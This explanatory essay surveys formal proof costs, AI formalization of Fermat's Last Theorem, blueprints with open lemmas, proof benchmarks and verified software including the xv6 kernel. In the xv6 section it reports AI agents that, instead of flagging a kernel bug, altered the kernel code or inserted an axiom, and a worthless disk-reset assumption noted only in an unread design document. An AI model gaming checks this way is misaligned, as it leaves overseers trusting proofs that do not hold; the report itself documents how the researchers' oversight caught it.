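The usual measure of how much work a formal proof takes is the de Bruijn factor, the length of the formal proof divided by the length of the informal proof it formalizes. N. G. de Bruijn, who created the early formal language Automath, put the ratio at "something like 10 or 20" for very careful mathematical writing. He also observed that it stayed constant through a book, as *Univalent Foundations and the UniMath Library* (2017) recounts.

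A 30-page proof with 35 lines per page has 1,050 lines. Its formal version would have 4,200 lines at a factor of 4, 21,000 at a factor of 20, and 1,050,000, or 30,000 pages, at a factor of 1,000. *A Mechanised Proof of Gödel's Incompleteness Theorems using Nominal Isabelle* (2021) does the same calculation for a real proof. The informal version also had about 1,050 lines, and the version in Isabelle, another proof assistant, had 12,400, a factor of about 12.

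| Field | Result | Factor |
|---|---|---|
| Combinatorics | A special case of the union-closed conjecture | Just under 1 |
| Logic | A textbook-style treatment of first-order logic | 5.4 |
| Logic | Gödel's incompleteness theorems | 12 |
| Foundations of analysis | Construction of the real numbers | 6.4 |
| Number theory | The prime number theorem | 7.7 (estimate) |
| Number theory | Dirichlet's theorem on primes | 19.9 (estimate) |
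| Number theory | Irrational and transcendental infinite series | 13, 21 and 25 |
| Set theory | A theorem of Nash-Williams | 20 or more |
| Complexity theory | Theorems about Turing machines with several tapes | About 1,000 (unconfirmed) |

The mathematical field explains less of the variation than the table suggests, since the factor ranges from about 8 to 25 within number theory alone. *A Formalisation of a Special Case of the Union-Closed Conjecture in Isabelle/HOL* (2026) attributes its low factor to good automation and to a library that already contained the background theory. The formalization has 240 lines, even though 53 of them prove things that the original paper left out. Missing steps had a much larger effect in *Irrationality and Transcendence Criteria for Infinite Series in Isabelle/HOL* (2021), where the factor of 25 is for a paper by Erdős and Straus that skipped many intermediate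 arguments.

The estimates also depend on the software. The two estimates for theorems about primes come from *Formalization of the prime number theorem and Dirichlet's theorem* (2016), which used Metamath. Metamath stores every inference, while an Isabelle file contains instructions from which the computer works out the details.

The factor even depends on how length is measured. *A simplified framework for first-order languages and its formalization in Mizar* (2012) reports a factor of 5.4 for the original files but 3.3 after compression, because formal text is more repetitive. *Formalising Ordinal Partition Relations Using Isabelle/HOL* (2020), which gives the figures for Nash-Williams's theorem and the real numbers, says the factor can be regarded as a measure of cost but calls it "highly inexact".

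The figure of 1,000 is the least reliable. It comes from a reader's comment on Computational Complexity about three entries in Isabelle's public archive. All three build on definitions from *Multitape Turing Machine Substrate* (Salamon and Wehar, 2026), for which Claude did the proof engineering. Neither the comment nor the archive's description of those definitions gives a calculation for the figure.

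A very high factor is still plausible for this subject. Salamon and Wehar's (2026) *Multitape Alphabet Enlargement and the Linear Speedup Theorem*, an entry built on the same definitions, proves that a machine can run faster by packing several symbols into one and handling several steps at a time. The idea takes a few sentences to explain, but a formal proof has to track every tape and reading head as the machine unpacks and rewrites its symbols. Another reader of the blog, who pointed to a mostly AI-written library of complexity theory, thought AI authorship affected length much more than the subject did. The comments don't show how much of the 1,000 is due to each.

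A longer formal proof also takes more work to compare with the paper it formalizes. *A correspondence problem for mathematical proof* (2026) counted about 97 theorems, numbered formulas and definitions in Maryna Viazovska's paper on packing spheres in eight dimensions. The human-written formalization had about 1,362 declarations shortly before an AI completed it. To check whether the formal proof follows the paper, a reader has to work out which declarations correspond to which parts of the paper.

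### From pages to whole theories

Formalization was very slow before AI could do much of the work. Floris van Doorn, a mathematician at the University of Bonn, says in Spektrum's *Beweisprüfer und KI* that formalizing a one-page textbook proof takes several days or even weeks, even when all the necessary concepts are already in the library. The Mizar project on first-order logic was a little faster, taking 284 days for 80 pages, or about half a week per page. At that rate, a 30-page paper would take about 15 weeks.

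Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem was expected to take years. Kevin Buzzard has £1 million over five years for his formalization, and he promised his funder only to reduce the theorem to results known in the 1980s. In August 2026, a small team at Anthropic set Claude to work on formalizing the entire proof. The work took 11 days, according to Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean*.

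The argument is essentially the one that Andrew Wiles and Richard Taylor published in 1995. A counterexample to the theorem would produce an unusual elliptic curve, a Frey curve. Wiles's method shows that this curve must correspond to a modular form, a highly symmetric function, and a theorem of Kenneth Ribet then leads to a modular form that cannot exist. Buzzard explains in his blog post Xena's *FLT* (2026) that Anthropic's new work covers prime exponents from 17 upwards. An earlier formalization had covered the smaller ones.

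Dozens of Claude agents worked in parallel on Prove2Me, a platform designed for this kind of collaboration (Chen, Lu et al., *Prove2Me*, 2026). It stores each theorem's statement separately from its proof. An agent can prove a hard theorem by assuming several easier ones, which then become tasks for other agents. The original theorem counts as proved once all of those are proved.

Other agents usually checked that a statement was true before anyone tried to prove it. This caught several false statements early. One false lemma passed its first review, but a second agent found a counterexample by computing a case that the first reviewer had only argued about. The agents also overestimated how long the work would take. On the morning of the fifth day, they planned to spend one to three weeks finishing a theorem by Barry Mazur, and they finished it that evening.

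The final proof contains 29,511 theorems and about 13 million lines of Lean. People wrote only the one-line statement of Fermat's Last Theorem, although they occasionally told the agents what to prioritize. The agents had to build large theories that Mathlib lacked, including modular curves and their Jacobians. No expert had to approve the definitions in those theories, because they appear only inside the proof.

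Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* says that the run produced about six billion output tokens, which are small pieces of text. The company doesn't give a price or the number of hours people spent. A commenter on Hacker News estimated about $300,000, assuming $50 per million output tokens, the price the commenter gave for a comparable Claude model. The estimate leaves out input tokens, so a customer would have paid more at that rate, though Anthropic's own cost may have been lower. The commenter thought the estimate was too high because of caching, but caching only makes repeated input cheaper.

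A cost of $300,000 works out to about $10 per theorem. Buzzard describes the formalized material as thousands of pages of literature. If that means 3,000 pages, the cost was about $100 per page, and the de Bruijn factor was about 120, assuming 35 lines per page. Counting only Wiles's 129-page paper would give a factor of about 2,900, but the Lean code also proves many results that his paper could cite.

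Smaller projects need much less computing. The table includes an experiment by Anthropic researchers and a textbook project that Chen and colleagues describe.

| Project | Time | Reported resources |
|---|---|---|
| Fermat's Last Theorem | 11 days | Six billion output tokens; no price given |
| Vinogradov's theorem that every large enough odd number is a sum of three primes | 3 days | Three personal Claude Max subscriptions; no human hours given |
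| A 500-page graduate textbook on combinatorics | About a week | A five-figure budget |

If the textbook's budget was in dollars, it came to between $20 and $200 per page. At that rate, a 30-page research paper would cost $600 to $6,000 to formalize. This estimate is rough because a research paper usually leaves out more steps than a textbook and may need concepts that nobody has formalized.

The price per page also covers incorrect translations. Chen and colleagues cite an audit, with Lean as the judge, in which only about 43% of proved statements were faithful. If the textbook project had the same rate, each faithful page would have cost more than twice as much.

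### Long proofs that nobody reads

Large AI-written proofs contain a lot of repetition. About two weeks after the run, Anthropic asked Claude to compare its proof with Buzzard's project. By Claude's count, roughly two in five theorem statements in the proof files repeated a statement from another file word for word, and about a fifth of all lines were copies. One basic lemma appeared in more than 300 files.

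Most of this follows from how the agents divided the work. In an ordinary Lean project, changing one file means recompiling everything that depends on it, and Chen and colleagues say this slows down large groups of agents. Prove2Me avoids the delay by checking each proof against only the statements it uses. But an agent that needs a small lemma may prove it again in its own file instead of looking for an existing copy. Nearly a third of the code, by bytes, is automatically generated settings that keep each file's environment stable.

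The repetition means that checking the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem takes a lot of computing time, though it doesn't make the theorem any less certain. A full build takes 5 hours and 52 minutes on a machine with 96 processor cores, or about 560 core-hours. Buzzard found that compiling the proof took nearly 20 times as long as compiling Mathlib.

Formal proofs also take more work to maintain. When Anthropic moved the project from Lean 4.30 to 4.33, with the matching version of Mathlib, 26% of the 29,511 proof files changed and 19% needed individual repairs. Someone who only wants the theorem can avoid this work by keeping the old versions, because the proof remains valid. But mathematicians using a newer Mathlib can't easily import a proof that compiles only with an old version.

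Other projects may find this formalization hard to reuse because the agents proved major theorems only in the special cases they needed. The project's documentation warns against citing them as the general results, and anyone who needs Ribet's theorem in full would have to prove more. Still, the formalization does have many layers that depend on each other, and Buzzard considers AI formalizations "robust enough to be built upon".

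Moving the material into Mathlib would also require people to review it. Mathlib had more than 2,600 proposed changes waiting in mid-2026, and its rules require contributors to understand everything an AI has written for them. Claude suggested that people write new versions for the library, using Claude's files as a reference. Buzzard is continuing his own project partly for this reason. He's adding general definitions to Mathlib and writing a guide that lets people explore the modern proof, which differs from the one Claude formalized.

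People also learn from formalizing a proof themselves. The union-closed project reports that rethinking the definitions and steps gave its members a better understanding of the argument. A company that leaves the whole job to agents saves the labour but loses most of that benefit.

### When formalizing is cheaper than expert review

Formalizing a result is worth the money when the expert time it saves costs more than the computing. As a formula, this means

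(*R* − *S*) × *w* > *p* × *c* / *q*.

Here *R* is the number of hours experts would need to review the whole argument, and *S* is the number they would need to check only the formal statement and its definitions. An hour of their time costs *w*. The paper has *p* pages, and formalizing a page costs *c*, assuming that a failed attempt costs as much as a successful one. The share of attempts that succeed is *q*.

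Formalizing a 30-page paper at $20 to $200 per page costs $600 to $6,000. If we assume that experts cost $100 per hour and every attempt succeeds, formalization has to save 6 to 60 hours of expert time to pay for itself. If checking the statement takes 5 hours, a full review would have to take more than 11 hours at the low price or 65 at the high one. If only half of the attempts succeed, these thresholds rise to 17 and 125 hours.

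*R* should include the hours of everyone who would otherwise check the proof independently. Two referees who each need 40 hours contribute 80, so an important result that many people want to verify is a good candidate for formalization. If the formal statement needs dozens of new definitions, *S* may be nearly as large as *R*, and formalizing could then take more work than review even if the computing were free.

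The formula leaves out maintenance, and it covers only correctness, which is just part of what a journal's referees judge.

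## What is a partly formalized argument worth?

An author who lacks the resources to formalize a whole argument, or an AI that gets stuck partway, can still deliver a formal proof with gaps. Lean then confirms that the theorem holds if the missing pieces do. The value of this result depends on which pieces are missing.

### How a blueprint works

Large Lean projects can spend months or years half finished. Many track their progress with a blueprint, a plan of the proof as a graph of definitions and lemmas that shows which parts already exist in Lean and what depends on what. Patrick Massot created his tool for making blueprints in 2020 because he needed it for a project about turning a sphere inside out, according to *Lean blueprints*, the tool's page on PyPI, a public index of software.

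The work starts from an ordinary mathematical text, as Paulson (2024) explains in *PlasTeX & blueprint*. Its authors split the proof into definitions and lemmas and mark which others each one uses, and the software draws a graph of these dependencies. People who know Lean then write the formal statement of every lemma, with the placeholder `sorry` instead of a proof. After that, anyone can pick an open lemma and prove it.

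The lemmas can be proved in any order, because Lean checks a proof only against the statements of the lemmas it uses. Commelin and Topaz (2023), in *Abstraction boundaries and spec driven development in pure mathematics*, describe each `sorry` as a mathematical debt, meaning that someone must eventually supply the missing proof but nobody has to wait for it. When a paper promises to justify a claim later, readers are left wondering whether the argument is circular. They don't have to worry about this in Lean, which tracks every dependency.

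### Five lemmas, two of them open

Leaving out 2, every prime has the form 4*k* + 1 or 4*k* + 3. Infinitely many have the form 4*k* + 3, and the proof splits into five lemmas. (*N*! means 1 × 2 × … × *N*.)

| Statement | Uses | Proof in Lean |
|---|---|---|
| A: Every whole number above 1 has a prime factor | – | Yes |
| B: A product of numbers of the form 4*k* + 1 has that form too | – | Yes |
| C: Every number of the form 4*k* + 3 has a prime factor of that form | A, B | Open |
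| D: 4 × *N*! − 1 has the form 4*k* + 3 | – | Yes |
| E: Every prime factor of 4 × *N*! − 1 is greater than *N* | – | Open |
| Theorem: For every *N*, some prime of the form 4*k* + 3 is greater than *N* | C, D, E | Yes, from C, D and E |

Here is the part of the Lean file that leads directly to the theorem:

```lean
theorem C (n : ℕ) (h : n % 4 = 3) :
    ∃ p : ℕ, p.Prime ∧ p ∣ n ∧ p % 4 = 3 := sorry

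theorem D (N : ℕ) : (4 * N.factorial - 1) % 4 = 3 := by
  have := N.factorial_pos
  omega

theorem E (N p : ℕ) (hp : p.Prime)
    (h : p ∣ 4 * N.factorial - 1) : N < p := sorry

theorem main_result (N : ℕ) :
    ∃ p : ℕ, p.Prime ∧ p % 4 = 3 ∧ N < p := by
  obtain ⟨p, hp, hdvd, h3⟩ := C _ (D N)
  exact ⟨p, hp, h3, E N p hp hdvd⟩
```

The proof of `main_result` applies C to the number in D to get a prime factor *p* of the right form, then uses E to show that *p* is greater than *N*. Lean has checked D, and it has checked that C, D and E together imply the theorem. The theorem is therefore true if C and E are true.

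Lemmas A and B have been proved, but they don't support the theorem yet, because they are meant for proving C and nobody has proved C.

For `main_result`, the `#print axioms` command lists `sorryAx` only once, however many proofs are missing, and doesn't show where they are. Lean's warnings name the unproved lemmas C and E when it compiles the file. An author can also declare these lemmas as axioms, so that `#print axioms` lists them by name, or make them hypotheses of the theorem. If they are hypotheses, the theorem's proof is complete and its statement includes C and E as assumptions.

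A blueprint's colours mark a similar distinction. In Massot's tool, a result turns green when its own proof is finished, and dark green once everything it depends on has a proof too. In this example, the theorem would be green and D dark green.

Massot's tool relies on a project's authors to enter the dependencies and progress marks, so these can be wrong. LeanArchitect, a newer tool, reads both from the Lean code. Zhu, Monticone and colleagues converted five existing projects to it and found missing connections and lemmas that nothing used (*LeanArchitect*, 2026). Massot had deliberately left automatic dependencies out of his tool and considered their absence an important feature, according to a forum discussion in the Lean community archive (2023). A graph made by hand can show how the authors expect to prove a lemma before any Lean proof exists, which is an advantage.

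### What "80% formalized" can mean

If someone now proves C, four of the five lemmas will have proofs and the argument will be 80% formalized. The proof will then be nearly finished, because the remaining lemma, E, is easy. A prime no greater than *N* divides *N*!, so if it also divided 4 × *N*! − 1, it would divide 1.

An attempted proof of a famous conjecture could have five lemmas, four of them routine and the fifth equivalent to the conjecture. Once the author has formally proved the four routine lemmas, the argument is 80% formalized, but the conjecture is no closer to being proved.

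Commelin and Topaz suggest giving each `sorry` a weight that estimates its difficulty and measuring progress by the total weight left. This would be better than counting lemmas, but someone has to estimate the difficulty of a proof that nobody has written in Lean, and experienced people can get this badly wrong.

A count of finished lemmas can also include lemmas that the final proof doesn't need. The Claude agents that formalized Fermat's Last Theorem proved 30,300 intermediate theorems and used about 29,500 of them, according to The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it*.

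### The Liquid Tensor Experiment

In December 2020, Peter Scholze asked the Lean community to check a theorem that he and Dustin Clausen had proved about "liquid vector spaces", which let mathematicians do analysis with algebraic methods. He was 99.9% sure of the theorem but wanted more certainty, because other people would use it without reading the proof and might never catch a mistake (Brasca 2022, *Maintenance of Lean's mathlib and the Liquid Tensor Experiment*).

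The volunteers noticed that the argument relied on a technical result numbered 9.4 in Scholze's lecture notes. They split the project into two parts, proving 9.4 and proving that 9.4 implies the main theorem. According to the project's code repository, Lean community's *lean-liquid*, the first part was announced on May 28th 2021 and the second was completed on July 14th 2022. By then about 15 people had written more than 77,000 lines.

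Kevin Buzzard, who took part in the project, compared the two parts in the discussion Schmitt started about his own half-formalized proof. The core was about 8 pages long and took six months to formalize, while the reduction to it was less than ten lines long and took over a year. If a page has 35 lines, the volunteers had formalized about 97% of the text when they announced Theorem 9.4, but only 30% of the project's time had passed.

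Those few lines relied on a large amount of algebra that Lean's library didn't have. Even the statement of the main theorem was incomplete for a while, because it involves Ext groups, whose definition in this setting depended on facts that nobody had yet proved in Lean. One step in Scholze's notes used results from homotopy theory that nobody had formalized either. The team replaced this step with a simpler construction, but it required a lemma they couldn't find in the literature, according to the Lean community's *Liquid Tensor Experiment*, a progress report written between the two milestones.

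Still, the first half of the formalization was already very valuable to Scholze, who wrote in June 2021 that it had verified the entire part of the argument he was unsure about. A partial formalization is most useful when it covers the steps that people doubt, even if most of the work is in other steps.

The project also showed that people can formalize an argument together without any of them understanding all of it. Commelin (2022), who led the work, says in *Breaking the one-mind-barrier* that his attempts to understand the proof on paper "all failed dramatically". He recommends writing the statements first and the details later, because changing a statement is easy until a library has been built on it. The team sometimes had to rework large finished proofs, which he describes as painful.

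### Two projects with open lemmas for volunteers

In November 2023, Terence Tao and three co-authors proved the polynomial Freiman–Ruzsa conjecture. The version they proved concerns sets of binary strings. If adding a set's members to each other produces few new strings, the set can be covered by a small number of shifted copies of a subspace no larger than the set. On November 18th, Tao published a guide to the blueprint for formalizing the proof, and volunteers finished the formalization in early December, after about three weeks.

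He wanted to formalize the proof just to show that it could be done, and his fame helped attract volunteers, according to the blog Computational Complexity (2026). Such projects can accept help from the general public because software checks each contribution automatically (Tao, 2025).

The prime number theorem, which describes how primes become rarer among larger numbers, took longer. Alex Kontorovich and Tao's project began in 2023, and software engineers slowly worked through the open lemmas in a few free hours at weekends. In June 2025, 57 early-career researchers came to a two-week Lean workshop at the Simons Foundation. Participants spent the second week proving the remaining lemmas, eight hours a day for five days, and Kontorovich then added the last step.

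The project continued with related results, and AI wrote some of the later proofs. Lean accepted an AI-written proof of one lemma connected with Erdős problem 392. Tao saw in the dependency graph that this proof used none of the surrounding lemmas, which the authors had expected it to need. Zhu and colleagues report that the lemma's formal statement turned out to be wrong.

### When AI writes the blueprint

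Zhu and colleagues also had AI systems write and fill in a whole blueprint for a multivariable version of Taylor's theorem, which approximates a function by polynomials. GPT-5 Pro wrote the proof in English, then a Lean file in which `sorry` stood in for the proof of every lemma. The AI prover Aristotle tried to fill the gaps, GPT-5 Pro revised the plan, and Aristotle tried again, but three lemmas still lacked Lean proofs.

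Aristotle had failed on them because GPT-5 Pro had stated intermediate lemmas incorrectly. Those statements used Lean's ordinary derivative for a function on an interval, but the ordinary derivative at an endpoint also depends on values outside the interval. A person made the statements true by switching to the derivative within the interval, then proved the remaining lemmas by hand. Asking GPT-5 Pro to refine the blueprint hadn't reliably fixed such problems, partly because Aristotle returned little more than a list of the lemmas it couldn't prove.

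That experiment used models from 2025. On June 26th 2026, Boris Alexeev announced that he had steered a newer OpenAI model, Sol, to a complete formalization of a counterexample to a conjecture of Erdős. The formalization assumed only the axioms of mathematics, and Sol wrote its 1.2 million lines in three weeks. A month before the announcement, formalizing the number theory behind the counterexample had seemed like a fantasy to Buzzard, according to his post reproduced on skybrian-links. Advanced background theory is therefore a weaker excuse for leaving a lemma open than it was during the Liquid Tensor Experiment.

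### 26,116 steps from a textbook

*ProofGap* (Xie, Hui and colleagues, 2026) tests how much of an ordinary written solution AI can prove step by step. It breaks the solutions to 3,015 exercises from a well-known Russian collection of analysis problems into 26,116 claims. The model has to prove each claim in Lean, given the facts available at that point in the solution, including all the earlier steps.

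To produce these claims, a language model first rewrites the solution in a structured language, keeping the steps in order. Software then makes the notation and assumptions explicit and goes through the solution one step at a time. It turns each new assertion into a claim that later steps can assume, whether or not anyone has proved it. GPT-5.6 Sol translated the claims into Lean, and people reviewed the translations that other models had flagged.

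The table shows results for 280 of the steps and for the 280 complete exercises they come from. Each model had eight attempts at every step and every exercise.

| Model | Single steps proved | Complete exercises proved |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 87.9% | 21.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 87.9% | 13.9% |
| Kimi K3 | 81.1% | 8.9% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 67.5% | 5.0% |
| GLM-5.2 | 65.0% | 3.2% |
| DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B | 39.6% | 5.7% |

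Xie and colleagues tested only three small specialized provers on the full set. The best proved 35.4% of the steps and 4.3% of the exercises.

The columns differ so much partly because a model proving a single step is given the plan and the earlier results from the textbook. The difference is still encouraging for partial formalization, because a model that can't prove an exercise can often prove much of its solution. But even a high success rate on steps can leave most arguments incomplete. If a model had an independent 88% chance of proving each step, about two-thirds of nine-step solutions would have at least one unproved step.

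Every claim in the benchmark has a Lean proof that the models didn't see, so an open step in these results reflects a model's failure to prove it, not an error in the textbook. *FaithSieve* (2026), a system that uses Lean to evaluate individual steps of written proofs, likewise treats a failed or timed-out attempt as inconclusive. ProofGap doesn't test whether a model can recognize a false step, which a reviewer of new research would most like to know.

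### What reviewers gain, and what a false lemma costs

A partly formalized argument tells reviewers where to look. In the example about primes, they can skip the proof of the theorem and the proof of D, and concentrate on whether C and E are true. (They still have to check that the theorem's formal statement is the intended one.)

Schmitt's project shows how useful a partly formalized argument can be. The Lean part covered about 2.5 pages of inequalities, where it's easy to divide by zero or mix up an index, and left about one page of geometry for experts to read. He estimated that this gave him half the benefit of a full formalization for 0.01% of the work. The 0.01% is obviously a guess, but the comparison was reasonable in December 2025, when he thought the missing page could take years to formalize.

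The unproved lemmas can differ greatly in how well supported they are, but Lean marks them all with `sorry`. *Formalising Linear Elliptic PDE Theory in Lean 4* (2026) distinguishes four kinds of step. A step is "discharged" if Lean has checked its proof, "warranted" if it relies on a specific published source, "routine" if any competent mathematician could supply the proof, and "open" if nobody has justified it yet. These labels would help reviewers decide what to read first, although an AI might label a false step "routine".

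Suppose the author of the example had forgotten the condition in C and claimed that every number has a prime factor of the form 4*k* + 3. The number 5 has none, so the lemma is false. Lean would still accept a proof of the theorem from this lemma, but it would also accept a proof of 1 = 2 from it. The theorem about primes would still be true, but the Lean file would no longer be a reason to believe it.

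The false lemma would affect only the results that depend on it, so A, B, D and E would still hold. Once the author restored the condition, Lean would show which proofs needed changing. But an open lemma near the bottom of a large blueprint may support hundreds of results, and if it is false, they could all be worthless even though Lean has accepted their proofs.

The number of open lemmas matters too. If a reviewer is 95% sure of each one and the doubts are independent, there is a 90% chance that two open lemmas are both true, but only a 36% chance that twenty are all true. Reviewers therefore need to examine every open lemma that the theorem depends on, not just a random sample.

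## Can AI-written code be delivered with proofs?

An AI can deliver a formal proof with a program, just as it can with a theorem. The proof shows that whenever the input meets a precondition, the output meets a postcondition. These two conditions are the program's specification. For whole-number division, the precondition is that the divisor isn't 0. The postcondition is that the quotient times the divisor, plus the remainder, equals the original number, and that the remainder is smaller than the divisor.

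A proof covers every input that meets the precondition, not just the ones somebody tested. *AI Coding Benchmarks Need Proofs, Not Just Tests*, a position paper by Amrollahi, Karimi and colleagues, mostly from Stanford, calculates that a program that fails on one input in 10,000 still has a 90% chance of passing 1,000 random tests. It also mentions a bug in Java's binary search that went unnoticed for nearly a decade. The code added two positions to find their midpoint, and in very long lists the sum was too big for the number format. A proof would have caught this only if the numbers in the formal model could overflow too. Lean's natural numbers have no upper limit, so the same method is correct for them.

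### Specifying a sorting function

A sorting function should work on every list, so it needs no precondition. The obvious postcondition is that the output is in increasing order:

```lean
def Sorts (f : List Nat → List Nat) : Prop :=
  ∀ xs, (f xs).Pairwise (· ≤ ·)

theorem bad : Sorts (fun _ => []) :=
  fun _ => List.Pairwise.nil
```

`Pairwise (· ≤ ·)` means that no number is greater than a later one. The function in the theorem ignores its input and always returns an empty list. Since an empty list has no numbers in the wrong order, Lean accepts the proof that this function sorts.

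The specification also has to require that the output contains the same elements as the input:

```lean
def ReallySorts (f : List Nat → List Nat) : Prop :=
  ∀ xs, (f xs).Pairwise (· ≤ ·) ∧ (f xs).Perm xs
```

`Perm` means that one list is a rearrangement of the other, with the same number of copies of each element. Without the requirement about copies, a function could turn [2, 1, 2] into [1, 2]. Together, the two conditions allow only one correct output for each list.

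Even this specification doesn't limit how long the function can take. A function that tried every ordering until it found a sorted one would satisfy it, even though 20 different numbers have about 2.4 quintillion orderings.

### Connecting the program to the proof

The simplest approach is to write the program in Lean, so that the program and its proof are in the same language. Slides from Lean's developers describe how a general-purpose AI converted zlib, a C compression library, to Lean by itself. The AI also proved that decompressing compressed data gives back the original, provided the output size limit is large enough. The theorem doesn't guarantee that other software can read the compressed data, since it would also hold for a program whose compression and decompression both left the data unchanged. The Lean version also passed a test suite, which can catch some errors that the theorem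 doesn't rule out.

Most production code isn't written in Lean, but tools can translate some of it into Lean. Charon and Aeneas, run in sequence, do this for Rust, a language designed to prevent memory errors. Each Rust function becomes a Lean function with three possible outcomes: a normal result, a panic (Rust's emergency stop) or a run that never ends. A Lean proof can then rule out the last two. Microsoft is using Aeneas to verify SymCrypt, its main cryptographic library.

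In Dafny, a programming language, and Verus, a tool for Rust, programmers write preconditions and postconditions in the program itself. The software derives logical conditions from these and passes them to an automatic solver. This saves a lot of proof writing, but people have to trust more software, and the solver can be fragile. Leonardo de Moura created Z3, one of the best-known solvers, before he started Lean. According to the slides, small edits to a program could break Z3's proofs about whole programs.

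Speed may no longer be a reason to prefer Dafny. Velvet, a similar verifier built in Lean, used to take about three times as long as Dafny. After it moved to a new framework, it was faster in preliminary results on 24 of 27 benchmarks.

With all of these methods, a compiler still has to turn the verified program into machine instructions. People can avoid trusting the compiler by writing proofs about the machine instructions directly, but those proofs require far more detail.

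| Method | What people have to trust besides the proof checker |
|---|---|
| Write the program in Lean | Lean's compiler, or another tool that extracts runnable code |
| Translate Rust into Lean | The translator and the Rust compiler |
| Use Dafny or Verus | The tool that derives the conditions, the solver and the compiler |
| Verify the machine instructions | A formal model of the processor and devices |

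### Passing tests and finding proofs

Verina and VeriBench are collections of 189 and 153 programming tasks in Lean. Each task comes with a specification and tests. Amrollahi and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.1 write a program for every task. If the program passed the tests, the same model had up to 50 attempts to prove it correct and then up to 50 to prove that it failed on some input.

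| Benchmark and model | Passed the tests | Proved correct | Proved wrong | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verina, Claude Opus 4.6 | 142 | 29 | 0 | 113 |
| Verina, GPT-5.1 | 136 | 35 | 0 | 101 |
| VeriBench, Claude Opus 4.6 | 60 | 1 | 0 | 59 |
| VeriBench, GPT-5.1 | 44 | 1 | 0 | 43 |

Claude proved that only 20% of the Verina programs that passed the tests were correct, and GPT-5.1 proved 26%. But neither model proved any of these programs wrong, and Amrollahi and colleagues accept that most of the unproved ones are probably correct. The table therefore measures how often the models failed to provide a proof, not how often the tests missed a bug.

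To show that tests do miss bugs, the researchers turned to SWE-Bench, a benchmark made from real problems in open-source Python projects. They picked six bugs that the projects' own tests had missed and wrote a Lean specification for each, with a median length of 28 lines. The corrected code met the specification every time and the buggy code never did. (They had tried about twenty bugs and chose the six that were clearest to explain.)

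One of the six was in the mathematics library SymPy, in a function that generates derangements, which are rearrangements that leave nothing in its original place. The specification requires that every list the function accepts is a derangement. This is enough to catch the bug, but a function that accepted nothing would also meet the specification, as the researchers acknowledge. The first specification for sorting has the same weakness.

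### When the AI writes the specification too

CLEVER is a harder benchmark because the AI starts from an English description of a function. The AI has to write a formal specification and prove it equivalent to a reference specification written by a person. It also has to write the program and prove that it meets the reference. When CLEVER was new, the best systems completed all four steps on one of its 161 problems, with ten minutes for each problem.

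Sosso, Arora and Spitters (2026), in *Isomorphism Is Not Enough*, tried CLEVER with three newer agents.

| Agent | Wrote a valid specification | Proved it equivalent to the reference | Wrote a valid specification and a proved program |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code with Opus 4.6 | 98.8% | 41.6% | 96.2% |
| Codex with GPT-5.4 | 93.2% | 37.3% | 90.4% |
| OpenHands with Kimi K2.5 | 87.0% | 28.6% | 75.2% |

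These figures combine up to three runs for Claude and two for the others. The agents themselves judged which specifications were valid, and the researchers checked Claude's work for obvious errors. The last column leaves out four problems that were impossible because of defects elsewhere in the benchmark. Two of these would have required the agent to settle an open mathematical conjecture.

Most of the difference between the first two columns comes from flaws in CLEVER. Sosso and colleagues found 80 reference specifications that were arguably wrong, and the CLEVER team reviewed and accepted all of these findings. For another 13 problems, the English description had a second reasonable meaning, so a good specification could differ from the reference.

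The most common mistake, in 21 of the references, was misinterpreting the English description. In 15, the author had written "P and Q" instead of "if P, then Q". Suppose a function should return the largest number in a list if the list isn't empty. A specification that requires the list to be nonempty *and* the result to be its largest number is impossible to meet, because someone could give the function an empty list. CLEVER's equivalence test is also flawed here, because it treats any two impossible specifications as equivalent.

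A program can often be proved to meet a specification that is itself wrong. Lean accepted proofs that Claude's programs met 104 of the reference specifications, but 34 of those specifications were flawed. Anyone who relied on these proofs would have been misled about what about a third of the programs did.

Claude Opus 4.6 proved programs correct for 70 of CLEVER's 78 sound problems but only 29 of Verina's 189. The benchmarks differ, but so did the set-ups. On CLEVER, the model worked as an agent that could search Mathlib and revise a proof over many rounds, while on Verina it could write at most 4,096 tokens at a time. The set-up therefore probably accounts for much of the gap between tests and proofs in the Stanford paper, at least for short functions like these.

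### The xv6 kernel

Operating system kernels are much harder to verify than single functions. *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level* (Kaashoek and Zeldovich, 2026) verifies xv6, a small Unix-like teaching kernel with 6,657 lines of C and assembly. The proof is written in Rocq, another proof assistant, and has about 1.6 million lines, or 240 for every line of the kernel. Agents running Claude Code wrote most of it. The project took 102 days, including developing its framework.

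The main theorem guarantees that if a user types `echo hello world`, the system can print on the screen only "hello world" or one of a few listed errors. It also covers several other commands, files that must survive a power failure, and every possible timing of eight processor cores.

Timing makes kernels difficult because two cores can interfere with each other. Suppose both add 1 to a shared counter that holds 5. If both read the 5 before either writes, both write 6, and one addition is lost. Kernels prevent this with a lock that only one core can hold at a time.

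Kaashoek and Zeldovich use concurrent separation logic, in which proofs treat access to the counter as something that can be owned. While the lock is free, it owns the counter. A core that acquires the lock takes ownership and must return it when releasing the lock. Because no code can access the counter without owning it, the agents could prove each function correct as if nothing else were running. A general theorem then combines these proofs into one about the whole system.

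The proof is about the machine instructions, so it doesn't depend on the compiler. In one place, the compiler had replaced a division by 360 with a shift and a multiplication by a 64-bit constant, and the agents had to prove that this gives the same answer.

The work exposed 11 bugs, ten in the kernel and one in a program that comes with it. For example, one proof could not be completed because it depended on a directory still being in use. The kernel never checked this, so a program could create a file in a directory that another program had deleted, and the kernel could crash. Another bug could make a new program run leftover instructions from an old one.

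The agents sometimes tried to get around a bug instead of reporting it. When one couldn't prove that creating a file was safe, it changed the kernel's code, and on another attempt it added an axiom. Kaashoek and Zeldovich caught the first change because agents couldn't alter the official copy of xv6, and the second because an automatic report listed the axioms behind the main theorem.

They nearly missed a worse problem. For a while, the theorem about surviving power failures assumed that the disk was reset to its original contents at every restart, which made the theorem worthless. An agent had noted this in a long design document that nobody had read in full. They discovered the problem only when they asked whether all the work was finished.

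The finished theorem doesn't guarantee that the system ever responds. A computer that printed nothing would satisfy it, just as the empty list satisfied the first sorting specification, though anyone can start xv6 and see that it prints. The theorem also doesn't rule out one program reading another's data. If the user overwrites the shell (the program that reads commands), the theorem no longer limits what the screen can show, but it still guarantees that the kernel's own data stays consistent.

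### Rust code for cryptography and Linux

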